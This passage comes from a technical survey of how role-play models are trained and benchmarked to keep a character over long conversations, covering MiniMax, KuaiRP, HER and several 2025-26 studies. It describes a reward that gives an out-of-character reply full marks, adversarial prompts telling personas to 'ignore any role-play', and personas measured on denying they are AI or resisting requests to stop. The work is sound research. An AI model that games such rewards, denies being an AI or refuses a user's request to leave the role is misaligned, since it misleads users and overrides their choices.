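MiniMax then trains the model on the remaining data and stops when the variety of the model's output drops noticeably. The improved model goes back into the product, the annotators talk to it, and the cycle repeats. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* outlines the same process.

For long conversations, this stage has an advantage over the artificial dialogues because annotators see how the model carries on from its own mistakes, as it must in use. In the rewritten dialogues, somebody has already repaired the history. The annotators' reactions are still only an indirect measure of whether the model is following its character sheet. If the model writes at round 70 as if Marrow's missing fingers were still there, the reward drops only if the annotator notices and minds.

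MiniMax has not published the number of candidates, the interval between rewrites, or the number and length of the dialogues. It also reports no comparison with a model trained without the rewriting or the planner, so outsiders can't tell how much each step contributes, though each is a sensible response to a known fault.

### KuaiRP's template and simulated players

Kuaishou builds its models for characters in games. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* begins with a fixed template for character sheets, with fields for identity, history, speaking style, personality traits, the limits of the character's knowledge and sample dialogue. One optional field describes the player, so that a character can be casual with a friend and formal with a stranger. Another lists reactions to particular triggers. For example, Marrow might hide his left hand whenever somebody mentions Archangel.

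For the SFT data, Kuaishou took 12 characters from the novel behind its target game world and invented 13 more. Each character had one prompt for male players and one for female players, for a total of 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, played users with ten different profiles. The simulated users wrote with emojis, fragments and missing punctuation.

Simulated users are too cooperative without extra instructions, so the software inserts a temporary instruction before a user's turn. The instruction may be to change the subject, ask about something said earlier, test a detail from the character sheet, request a tool call or try to talk the character out of the role. Kuaishou found that this controls the user's behaviour better than editing the original system prompt because the instruction, like a reminder prompt, is close to the text the model is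 about to write.

Even so, a single dialogue rarely covers everything on a character sheet. If nobody asks Marrow about his past, the line about Archangel has no visible effect on the conversation in that training example. Kuaishou regards such lines as noise that could teach the model to ignore its instructions. It uses a method called reverse profile filtering, which compares each item on the sheet with the character's replies and deletes the items that never show up.

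The evidence that filtering helps is weak. Kuaishou scored its models with its own test, *TRACE Bench* (2026), which turns a character sheet into a checklist and has a simulated user work through it in conversation. On characters from the target game world, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 90.9% of the character items with filtering and 89.2% without, a difference similar to the variation of about 2 points between runs. The 4-billion-parameter model showed almost no difference (86.8% against 86.5%). Memory for earlier parts of the conversation was slightly worse with filtering in the larger model and clearly worse in the smaller one.

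Filtering could also remove prohibitions. If Marrow follows the rule never to speak as an AI, his replies may show no sign of it unless a simulated user challenges him.

### Why the training dialogues vary in length

Kuaishou first generated 20 dialogues of 15 turns for every pairing of character and user. The model trained on these got markedly worse in conversations of more than 10 turns. The company then replaced them with four dialogues at each of five lengths (5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns), which it says reduced the problem.

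The change cost almost nothing, because both designs contain 20 dialogues and 300 turns per pairing. They differ in how they distribute the turns:

| Position in the dialogue | Turns in the uniform set | Turns in the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 200 | 180 |
| 11 to 15 | 100 | 60 |
| 16 to 25 | 0 | 60 |

The mixed set has fewer examples from turns 11 to 15, where the original model had trouble, so more practice at those turns can't explain the improvement. A more likely reason is that the dialogues now extend well past those turns and end at different points, so the model is less likely to tie its behaviour to one length. Kuaishou does not publish turn-by-turn scores, so it is unknown how large the improvement is or whether it continues past turn 25.

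Kuaishou also compared two ways of fine-tuning its base model, Qwen3-8B. LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, easily taught the model to follow profiles and mark actions correctly but was poor at teaching facts about the game world. The company chose to train all the weights instead. LoRA might have been enough for a developer who needs only a steady character and a consistent format.

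### KuaiRP's reward, worked through

After SFT, three faults remained. Replies became too long more often as the conversation went on, the model sometimes broke the markup that separates actions from speech, and it occasionally copied sentences from its earlier replies. Kuaishou turned each fault into a test that a program can check, and combined them in one reward:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\ r_{\text{length}},\ r_{\text{diversity}})$$

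Each part is either 0 or 1. Taking the minimum means a reply earns 1 only if it passes all three tests, so the model can't make up for broken markup with fresh wording.

The format part checks the markup and the use of colons. The length part requires between 1 and 100 characters of text outside the action descriptions, a limit evidently meant for Chinese, in which 100 characters hold far more than in English. The diversity part compares every sentence in the reply with every sentence the character has already spoken, ignoring sentences of fewer than five characters. It breaks each sentence into overlapping pairs of characters, called 2-grams, and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

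$$J(a,b) = \frac{|G_2(a) \cap G_2(b)|}{|G_2(a) \cup G_2(b)|}$$

$G_2(a)$ is the set of 2-grams in sentence $a$. The formula divides the number of 2-grams the two sentences share by the number of distinct 2-grams in the two combined. If any pair of sentences scores above 0.4, the diversity reward is 0.

Suppose Marrow's only earlier reply is the one from round 1, "Four bells. Hold it still. I've sewn worse than that with eight fingers." He now replies, "Six bells. Hold your hand still. (threads the needle)". The brackets are used correctly, so the format reward is 1. The spoken part has 32 characters, so the length reward is also 1.

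For diversity, the closest match is between "Hold your hand still" and "Hold it still". Without spaces and capitals, "holdyourhandstill" has 16 different 2-grams and "holditstill" has 10. They share seven: ho, ol, ld, st, ti, il and ll. Together they have 16 + 10 − 7 = 19 different 2-grams, so their similarity is 7/19, or 0.37. "Six bells" and "Four bells" are slightly less similar, at 4/11. No pair exceeds 0.4, so the diversity reward is 1, and the reward for the whole reply is also 1.

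Small changes to the reply give different results:

| Marrow's reply | Format | Length | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six bells. Hold your hand still. (threads the needle) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six bells. Hold your hand still. (threads the needle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Six bells. Hold that still. (threads the needle) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I'm so sorry you're hurting. Let me fetch the laudanum. (pats his hand) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

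The second reply lacks a closing bracket. The third is too similar to "Hold it still" (8/14, or 0.57). The last reply drops Marrow's voice, his motives and the bells he is supposed to open with, but still gets the full reward because no part of the reward depends on the character sheet.

The reward can penalize a reply for following the character sheet. Marrow must open every reply with the ship's bells, which run only from one to eight, so he eventually has to repeat a call. A second "Six bells" has a similarity of 1 with the first, so the reply gets no reward. The exemption for very short sentences would cover many catchphrases in Chinese, but not "Six bells" in English.

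Kuaishou trains on the reward with GRPO, a form of RL in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt. Training makes replies more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it. The model learns only when the replies' scores differ, which is one reason Kuaishou chose faults that the model committed some of the time. If every reply in a group passes, the model can't learn from that group to prefer a faithful portrayal of Marrow to an unfaithful one, because both get the same score.

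The results match the design. On general characters, RL raised the 8-billion model's length score from 81.8 to 98.5 and its diversity score from 85.2 to 94.9, while character consistency stayed at about 86. The test measures length and repetition in nearly the same way as the reward, so the gains show that the model learned the rules, and not necessarily that people would enjoy the conversation more. Kuaishou acknowledges that neither the reward nor the test covers whether a character is interesting. (A later training stage, intended mainly to restore the model's ability to use tools, left these scores roughly where they were.)

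### HER's hidden plan and visible thoughts

In *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to plan each reply before giving it. HER is built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The researchers are from Fudan University and MiniMax, but HER is a separate model from M2-her.

HER thinks in two layers. The "system thinking" is a plan in the third person, in which the model works out how to portray the character. The "role thinking" is what the character thinks, in the first person, and it appears in the reply along with actions and speech. For round $t$, the model generates

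$$s_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S, x_{\le t}), \qquad y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S, x_{\le t}, s_t)$$

where $S$ is the character sheet and scenario, $x_{\le t}$ is the dialogue so far, $s_t$ is the plan and $y_t$ is the visible reply.

When the sailor begs for laudanum, the model might plan, "Marrow keeps the bottle for surgery. I should play him as curt, and have him refuse." The user then sees Marrow's thought, "That bottle has to last until Nantucket," followed by his reply, "Six bells. No. Bite on this."

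In a long conversation, the plan could remind the model of its persona, since it restates the relevant part just before the reply. The software deletes each plan afterwards. Plans averaged 580 tokens, so keeping them would add about 58,000 tokens to the history over 100 rounds. But once a plan is deleted, any intention in it is lost unless the visible text reflects it. If the model plans at round 20 to have Marrow confess something at round 60, it will have to think of the idea again.

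Novels contain plenty of dialogue but few such plans, so Du and colleagues reconstructed them from 29,081 conversations in 760 books. A language model first added thoughts to the characters' lines and varied the order of thought, action and speech. It then drafted a plan for each line and revised it using what the character went on to do. Finally, it checked the character description against the novel, adding facts that the dialogue relied on and removing unsupported ones. Kuaishou's filtering has a similar aim but can only remove material.

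Role-play has no single right answer, so the RL stage needs a way to judge the quality of replies. From about 300,000 pairs of better and worse replies, the researchers derived 51 principles, which cover areas such as character consistency, emotional continuity and plot. For each scene, their reward model selects the relevant principles, compares two replies on each one, and rates one reply as better or the two as tied.

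In one example, two divers, Rayford and Mac, are searching the Tigris for a wrecked plane. Rayford has hit his head but refuses to surface. In the first reply, Mac heads for the far bank and talks about working together. In the second, Mac pulls off his mask, points out how far the current has carried them, and warns that it will drag Rayford under. The reward model rated the second reply better on six of seven principles, including safety and consistency with Mac's character. It rated the first better only on realistic action, because taking off a mask underwater is questionable.

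During RL, a reward model compares a reply from the model in training with one from a frozen copy made after SFT. The reward is 1 if the reply from the model in training wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. On 4,739 pairs labelled by human experts, a reward model with fixed principles matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. Choosing principles case by case raised this to 86%, and comparing the replies side by side with written reasoning raised it to 93%.

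HER's reward therefore covers fidelity to the character, unlike KuaiRP's. HER's weakness is that its training conversations are short, averaging about 13 utterances, and the researchers split them into examples that each train a single reply. The model learns to choose a good next line in a short scene from a novel, but this doesn't show whether it can continue for 100 rounds from its own earlier lines.

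### What the training covers and what it leaves to chance

Training most reliably prevents faults that a program or judge can find in a single reply. A model like KuaiRP should keep its markup intact, stay below a length limit and avoid repeating itself, and it may well continue to do so in conversations longer than those it trained on. Training on MiniMax's repaired dialogues should also make confused identities and stalled plots less common, though the company doesn't report by how much.

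Gradual change is harder to catch. KuaiRP's length reward would not penalise Marrow's lines for growing from 20 characters to 95 over a conversation. It also excludes action descriptions, so his gestures could become steadily more elaborate without penalty. This probably did not happen on a large scale in Kuaishou's test dialogues, because the trained models did well on the test's length measure, which has no stated exemption for actions. The 2-gram test detects only repeated wording, so it would miss Marrow refusing the laudanum in the same way forty times in different words.

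*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from companionship. A character who ends every reply to an upset user with a question seems attentive in any one reply, but the habit becomes mechanical over a whole session. The paper also points out that a reward for one reply to a fixed conversation history can't reflect how that reply affects the rest of the conversation.

Their alternative builds 50-turn training dialogues in segments of 10 turns. Two models each continue the same history, a judge scores each segment as a whole, and the better one is added to the dialogue. The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on preferences between whole segments. People gave it an average rating of 3.37, compared with 3.22 for a version trained on preferences between single replies, and the gap in role consistency was larger (3.56 against 3.30). However, rewarding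 whole sessions with a GRPO-style method barely changed the average rating (3.35 against 3.34) and slightly lowered role consistency. Judging longer stretches is promising, but these results don't show that it reliably prevents drift, and the dialogues stop at 50 turns.

Long-range memory gets even less attention. Kuaishou's simulated users do ask about earlier events, but never more than 25 turns back, and its RL reward doesn't check the answers. If a model remembers at round 90 what the sailor confessed at round 3, that is probably because its base model can use a long context. In *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, Li and Wu (2026) instead revise the text given to the model, including the character's memory, the persona instructions and the prompt for each turn. In their internal evaluation over 100-round conversations, this cut the share of bad replies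 from 14.0% to 4.9%.

The quality of the teacher model also limits what a role-play model can learn. KuaiRP learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kuaishou describes no rewriting step like MiniMax's, so KuaiRP could have learned any drift in Claude's later turns. When Kuaishou repeated the training on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it found no stable improvement, because that model was already very consistent and the training data was outdated.

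Training also does little to ensure that models follow output rules it didn't cover. KuaiRP handles its own brackets well because a program checked them in every reply during RL. MiniMax adds format specifications to its character prompts, but it describes no training in which the model must retrieve evidence from an external memory and tag it in a prescribed way. M2-her's ability to do that depends on how well it can follow an unfamiliar instruction while staying in character.

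## Prompted and trained personas on the same base model

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of role-play training is to give one base model the persona by prompt alone and compare it with a further-trained copy of itself. Let $S_0(t)$ be the prompted model's score after $t$ rounds and $S_1(t)$ the trained model's score. The gap between them has two parts:

$$S_1(t) - S_0(t) = \underbrace{S_1(1) - S_0(1)}_{\text{head start}} + \underbrace{[S_1(t) - S_1(1)] - [S_0(t) - S_0(1)]}_{\text{difference in drift}}$$

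Compared with prompting, training a persona might produce better first replies, a slower decline over the conversation, or both. A study that scores only single replies can measure the first effect but not the second.

Many developers expect training to last longer. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on the subject, ranks prompting as the weakest way to control a character, surprisingly effective but not stable. Two studies from 2025 tested this over conversations long enough for drift to appear. Most of the other same-model comparisons use single replies or a few turns. (HER's benchmark scores also allow a comparison with Qwen3-32B, the model it started from.)

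### Simulated hearings and council meetings

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B to simulate the participants in public meetings. They collected recordings from an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, and matched each speech to its speaker. The prompted versions of the models had a description of the speaker, sample lines and figures on habits such as how often the speaker asked questions. The fine-tuned versions were also trained on the transcripts.

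To measure how recognisable each persona was, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to identify speakers from their real speeches. Speaker attribution accuracy, $A$, is the share of simulated speeches that the classifier assigns to the intended person. Drift is the change between the first and last tenth of the simulation:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{last 10\%}} - A_{\text{first 10\%}}$$

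If the classifier recognises 40% of a model's early speeches and 25% of its late ones, the drift is −0.15.

The researchers tested three models in three institutions, with and without labels for what a speech does, such as proposing a motion, which gave 18 comparisons. Fine-tuning reduced the average size of the drift, ignoring its direction, from 0.128 to 0.080, and brought the drift closer to zero in 12 of the 18 comparisons. The largest differences were in the court hearings. With only a prompt, GPT-OSS drifted by −0.448 with the labels and −0.383 without them. After fine-tuning, it drifted by +0.127 with the labels and −0.034 without them.

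This is modest evidence, because 12 or more wins out of 18 would still happen about 12% of the time if training made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss. Llama, which hardly drifted with a prompt, drifted slightly more after fine-tuning. A second measure was only whether a speech could plausibly come from the right person. On that measure, the fine-tuned models changed at least as much as the prompted ones in five of six averages.

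However, ignoring the direction of change is unfair to the fine-tuned models, because many of them became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the training examples contained earlier discussion, so the start of a simulation, when little has been said, was least like the training data.

The simulations also kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of discussion. That history was too short to dilute the prompt, so the drift in the prompted models probably had another cause, such as the simulated speakers picking up each other's phrasing. The study therefore can't show whether training reduces persona drift when the context holds 100,000 tokens.

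Another of their experiments shows more directly what the models learned in training. With a full prompt, the models without fine-tuning produced speeches that passed as the right person's 29% of the time. Without any prompt, this fell to 8%. The fine-tuned models reached 57% with the full prompt and 29% with none, so they did as well without a prompt as the others did with a full one. Removing the figures on speaking habits raised the fine-tuned models' rate to 80%, which suggests that a model that has already learned a character may do better with a shorter prompt.

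That benefit depends on knowing the characters in advance. A company could train a model on Silas Marrow if he were a fixed part of its game, but a companion app whose users write thousands of new characters needs a model that can play ones it wasn't trained on.

### Reinforcement learning for consistency

Merrill and Srivastava's models learned by imitation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with RL on Llama 3.1 8B. The model played a patient in therapy, a student with a preferred way of learning, or someone getting to know a stranger. Another model played the therapist, the teacher or the stranger.

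The researchers defined three measures of consistency. Each depends on a model judge, $J$, which returns 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they conflict. For a persona description $P$ and replies $r_1$ to $r_T$:

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** compares each reply with the persona description: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$. If Marrow mentions his ten good fingers, that line scores 0.
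- **Line-to-line consistency** compares each reply with all the character's earlier ones: $\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$. Because of the minimum, a single conflict is enough to give the line a 0.
- **Q&A consistency** tests the character with questions during the conversation: $\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$. Here $a_k$ is the correct answer to question $k$ according to the description, and $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is the model's answer after turn $t$. One question might be where Marrow lost his fingers.

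Line-to-line consistency alone can be misleading. In tests of prompted models at different conversation lengths, Llama and Mistral became less consistent with their personas in longer conversations but more consistent with their own earlier lines. For example, if Marrow wrongly claims to have ten fingers at round 40 and again at round 60, the two claims are consistent with each other but not with his persona.

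The researchers trained the model with PPO, an RL algorithm, and rewarded each reply in a full conversation for its prompt-to-line consistency. They compared the result with the prompted model, SFT alone, and KTO, which learns from a fixed set of replies marked as good or bad. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency by the number of lines in the conversation, about half of which belong to the persona.

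| Persona | Method | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines | 60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt only | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Patient | SFT | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Patient | RL (PPO) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Student | Prompt only | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Student | SFT | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Student | RL (PPO) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Chat partner | Prompt only | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
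| Chat partner | SFT | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Chat partner | RL (PPO) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

RL clearly beat imitation for the patient and the student, but the two were practically tied for the chat partner. Imitation made the patient less consistent than prompting alone did, and KTO made it much less consistent still, with a score of 0.17 in the longest conversations. One likely reason is that the training dialogues came from three small prompted models and contained the faults the project was meant to fix.

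The prompted model got steadily worse with length only when it played the patient. In that role, the RL-trained model scored 0.22 higher than the prompted one in the shortest conversations and 0.31 higher in the longest, so about 70% of the final advantage was already there after 10 lines. These scores are averages over whole conversations, which hides some of the decline at the end. If the longer conversations began much like the shorter ones, the last 20 of 60 lines would score roughly 0.44 with a prompt and 0.86 after RL. The RL-trained patient still slipped a little, although the paper describes its consistency as stable or improving with length.

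The prompted chat partner instead got its own life story wrong from the start and did better in longer conversations. For example, one persona, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery, but in his first line he said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. This is character hallucination rather than drift, and training fixed it.

The comparison favours RL in several ways. The reward was also the main test, and the test conversations reused personas from the training data. The judge scored each line without the rest of the conversation, so a vague remark that contradicted nothing could pass. A separate model judge gave the trained patient only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, but without a score for the untrained patient, we can't tell whether training caused this. However, people agreed with the judge's prompt-to-line verdicts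 75 to 90% of the time, depending on the task, so the measure does partly reflect human judgment.

The most useful comparison for a developer may be with larger prompted models. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.97 as the chat partner and 0.95 as the student, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.99 and 0.97. The trained 8-billion-parameter model had almost no advantage in those two roles. But as the patient, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.64 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen.

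The patient persona has to stay depressed while a therapist is kind and helpful, which conflicts with the cheerful manner of an ordinary assistant. The student and chat partner personas don't conflict with that manner, so training may matter most when a persona goes against the model's default behaviour. Marrow, who refuses to comfort anyone, is more like the patient than the other two.

### Role-play data that makes a model worse

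Training on role-play dialogues can also make a model worse at role-play. *AdaMARP* fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished general-purpose assistant, on three published role-play datasets and one of its own. It tested the original model and the four fine-tuned copies on CharacterBench, which scores single replies, and on its own AdaptiveBench, in which a judge scores complete 20-turn dialogues from 0 to 10.

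| Further training | CharacterBench | AdaptiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 8.37 |
| BeyondDialogue | 3.43 | 6.61 |
| Crab | 3.59 | 6.88 |
| CoSER | 3.54 | 8.15 |
| *AdaMARP*'s own data | 3.68 | 8.72 |

Training on any of the three published datasets lowered both scores. AdaptiveBench requires the model to mark thoughts and surroundings, handle several characters and follow changes of scene. The paper gives three reasons for the drop on this test: some of the datasets lack those marks, some contain only conversations between two people, and few of their dialogues include scene changes. A model trained on them learns habits that don't suit the test, whereas the assistant without this training follows the instructions in its prompt.

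This explains less about the CharacterBench results, where the drops are much smaller and the average combines gains and losses. Memory for earlier dialogue improved from 3.64 to 4.13 with Crab and 4.06 with CoSER, while human-likeness fell from 3.00 to 2.82 with Crab and 2.68 with CoSER. In a long conversation, better memory might be worth a slightly less human-like character, but neither benchmark measures how the balance changes over time. CharacterBench scores one reply at a time, and AdaptiveBench gives each dialogue a single set of scores instead of comparing its beginning with its end.

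The success of *AdaMARP*'s own dataset also calls for some caution. The test scenarios came from the same artificial collection as part of the training data, so the model had already been trained on similar scenarios. On the outside benchmark, it scored only 0.04 higher than the untrained model. Still, human evaluators who compared pairs of AdaptiveBench dialogues preferred the trained version about 80% of the time.

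The benefit was smaller in larger models. Training on the *AdaMARP* data raised AdaptiveBench scores by 0.35 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.14 for the 14-billion model and 0.10 for the 72-billion model. These results, together with those for the chat partner and the student, suggest that small models gain the most from role-play training, provided the data suits the task. Some of the damage from unsuitable data may come from the loss of general abilities. When the researchers mixed general instructions into their data for a Llama model, its CharacterBench score rose from 3.52 to 3.57.

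### Trying to break the character

Another way to compare prompting and training is to put pressure on the persona. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test called *Personascope*, which includes a measure of how deeply a model adopts a persona. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines whether the model identifies as the character, denies being an AI, avoids admitting that it is role-playing, resists attempts to make it stop, and treats the persona as more fundamental than the assistant.

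The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort in four ways. The persona reached a depth of 0.99 with a short system prompt, 0.72 with fine-tuning, 0.59 with fine-tuning that tied it to special tags in the prompt, and 0.48 with examples in the context. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, so the differences appeared only under closer questioning. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost the same scores, and rewording the prompt made little difference as long as it kept the instruction to stay in character.

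When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort," depth was still 0.85, but the model's answers to moral and harmful questions changed much less. On a separate scale of how far its values had shifted towards harm, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.64 under the full prompt. The name was enough for the model to adopt the identity, but it needed an explicit instruction to answer in character before it acted on Voldemort's motives. A developer who writes only a name and a biography may therefore get a character who sounds right but still behaves like an assistant.

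Berczi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can instill a persona at least as deeply as fine-tuning in permissive models, which readily take on a persona. Llama 3.3 70B also reached 0.96 when prompted to play Voldemort, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35. The direct comparison with fine-tuning covers only GPT-4.1 and two personas, Voldemort and Stalin. Both are famous, so the model had already learned a great deal about them in training, and a two-sentence prompt was enough to elicit it. For an invented character like Marrow, the model would have only the information in his character sheet.

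The test also doesn't measure how long the prompted Voldemort persona would last. Most of the exchanges are short. One item runs to nine turns, but it measures whether the model becomes more willing to give harmful answers, not whether the persona fades.

A reader who commented on the post was sceptical, because an earlier project had found that trained personas resist adversarial prompts much better than prompted ones. In that project, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to be assistants with 11 different characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. The training then had two stages:

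1. A larger model, told to follow the statements, answered a set of prompts in character. The smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones.
2. The smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on these texts.

In the test, each model received 500 requests with added instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer as its true self. A classifier tried to identify the character from each answer. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models stayed recognisable more often and had the best average results of all the methods.

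Another of their tests is closer to a long conversation. The original model answered a request in its ordinary assistant voice, the user said "Tell me more," and a trained model wrote the next reply. The default voice in the history could pull the character back towards it. On how well the classifier could recognise their characters, models scored between 0.66 and 0.84 after only the first stage of training and between 0.86 and 0.95 after both. The second stage, in which the model learns from its own reflections and conversations, evidently helped it resist an out-of-character history. But the test covers only one follow-up reply and doesn't include a prompted persona, so it can't show how much a prompted persona would have lost, or what would happen after fifty such replies.

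The two projects asked models similar questions and got opposite results, but they differ in at least two ways that could explain this. As the commenter suggested, larger models may be better at following a system prompt. Maiya and colleagues trained no model above 10 billion parameters, whereas GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B are far more capable. The training also differed, since *Personascope*'s fine-tuning was narrow, while *Open Character Training* deliberately taught a manner of speaking and then reinforced it with the model's own writing. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the full two-stage training on a 70-billion-parameter model and comparing the result with the same model prompted to stay in character.

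Prompted and trained models can also differ in how they follow an instruction to stop role-playing. For a prompted model, the obvious way to obey is to drop the character. A model trained to be sarcastic by default has no other default persona, so it can follow the instruction and remain sarcastic. This resistance is useful in an assistant with a fixed personality, but in a game or companion app it is a fault if it keeps users in the story, which they sometimes have good reason to leave.

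*Character training side effects* builds on the method from *Open Character Training*. It combined three trained characters with three prompts to see how much each influenced the model's behaviour. A model trained to be loving was more robust to different prompts than the same model trained to be malicious, presumably because the loving character is closer to the assistant's original manner.

### Outside the training setting

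The characters trained into the released *Open Character Training* models often don't appear when the models do something other than chat, as they should if training had made each character its model's default. In chat, the same classifier identified ten of the characters with scores between 0.86 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When the models worked as agents, using software tools to complete a task and then sending an email, the scores for the email text fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the character remained.

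Part of the drop may come from the classifier, which was trained on chat replies and may be worse at judging emails. A model might also reasonably hold back its sarcasm in a work email. Still, much of the trained character seems to depend on the conversation looking like the ones in training. The character may therefore weaken in role-play applications that use tools or structured output, where the surrounding text can look very different from an ordinary chat.

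Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, studied the same problem more systematically. They fine-tuned eleven Qwen and Llama models on role-play data and tested them on three kinds of change: users from five other languages and cultures instead of English, fictional characters instead of real people, and dialogues with eight turns instead of four or with rephrased questions. The further the test data was from the training data, the more the models' replies tended to lose to reference replies.

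The researchers also wanted a measure that did not depend on a judge's opinion. They used mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A good role-play reply should depend heavily on who the user is, who the character is and what they have said. Their measure compares this dependence in the model's replies, $Y_\theta$, with the dependence in the reference replies, $Y$:

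$$\text{R-EMI} = I(X_R; Y_\theta) - I(X_R; Y)$$

$X_R$ is everything the model receives, plus a short piece of reasoning about how the parts fit together. The loss from a change of setting, called R-EMID, is R-EMI on familiar data minus R-EMI on new data. Li and colleagues proved an upper limit on this loss:

$$\text{R-EMID} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,\hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D_u} + \sqrt{D_a} + \sqrt{D_d}\right) + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

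$D_u$, $D_a$ and $D_d$ are the distances between the training and test data for users, characters and dialogues. $\hat{H}$ reflects how uncertain the replies are, and $\Delta$ reflects how far the model's replies are from the references. Because the three distances add up, the worst case is higher when an unfamiliar user talks to an unfamiliar character in an unusually long dialogue than when only one of these changes occurs. The formula gives an upper bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

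In the experiments, a change of user was the greatest risk. RL improved performance on unfamiliar data more reliably than SFT, which agrees with the results for the patient and the student. More varied training data helped only sometimes, and simply including reasoning in the training did not help.

The test could not detect gradual drift, so the finding about users does not mean that long conversations are safe. The longest dialogues had only eight turns, and the researchers made them by recombining shorter ones and scored a single reply to each.

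## Benchmark scores over 20 rounds and 100 turns

Comparisons between prompted and trained copies of the same model rarely run long enough to show which would keep a character over 100 turns. Role-Play Bench, which MiniMax published alongside M2-her, does run that long, and M2-her ranked first on it, ahead of the leading general-purpose models of late 2025. M2-her ranked lower on two shorter tests, placing sixth of 17 models on the CoSER test, which uses scenes from novels, and 13th of 26 on Kuaishou's TRACE Bench. What counts as an error differs between the tests, which explains much of the difference in rankings.

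### How Role-Play Bench works

MiniMax drew character settings in Chinese and English from its library, and its staff wrote a scenario for each. The model under test then generates three self-play conversations of 100 turns for each setting. MiniMax reports 300 conversations, which fits 100 settings. However, it also mentions 100 settings in each language, which would make 600 conversations.

The released dialogues show that a turn is one message. Each dialogue has 102 messages, alternating between the character and the user. The first message on each side is written in advance, and the model writes the other 100, half as the character and half as the user. The conversations therefore have about half as many rounds as those in the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues.

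The amount of text varies much more than the number of turns. The shortest released English dialogue has about 8,600 characters and the longest about 593,000, including formatting.

People disagree about which reply is best, so the benchmark measures clear mistakes. MiniMax gives the example of a prickly character who hides her affection. If a user asks "Do you like me?", she could give many good answers, but "Yes, I really like you" is plainly wrong. A model judge checks only the character's replies for such errors, in chunks of 20 turns, and gives scores from 0 to 100 in three areas.

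| Area | Weight | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 50% | Mixed languages, repeated phrases, physically impossible events, confusion about who is who, contradictions |
| Stories | 25% | Monotonous sentences, stalled dialogue, vague content, repeated plot, abrupt plot turns, out-of-character behaviour |
| User Preferences | 25% | Speaking for the user, ignoring the user, leaving nothing to reply to, deflecting intimacy without good reason |

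MiniMax does not say how much of the earlier conversation the judge receives when it scores each 20-turn chunk. If it receives only the character sheet and the current chunk, it would miss some long-range errors. It would catch Silas Marrow claiming to have ten fingers, which contradicts his sheet. But if he mentioned a brother at turn 12 and said at turn 88 that he had never had one, the judge would miss the contradiction.

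### Where M2-her's lead comes from

The overall score is a weighted average. For M2-her it is

$$0.5 \times 80.55 + 0.25 \times 79.97 + 0.25 \times 97.51 = 84.65$$

The last column below comes from Du and colleagues, whose paper on HER reprints the benchmark's results in more detail.

| Model | Overall | Worlds | Stories | User Preferences | Out-of-character item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2-her | 84.65 | 80.55 | 79.97 | 97.51 | 91.66 |
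| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 80.64 | 72.83 | 81.73 | 95.18 | n/a |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.63 | 76.62 | 72.21 | 97.05 | 89.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.62 | 67.23 | 82.10 | 89.90 | 94.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.60 | 62.72 | 83.87 | 93.08 | 90.25 |

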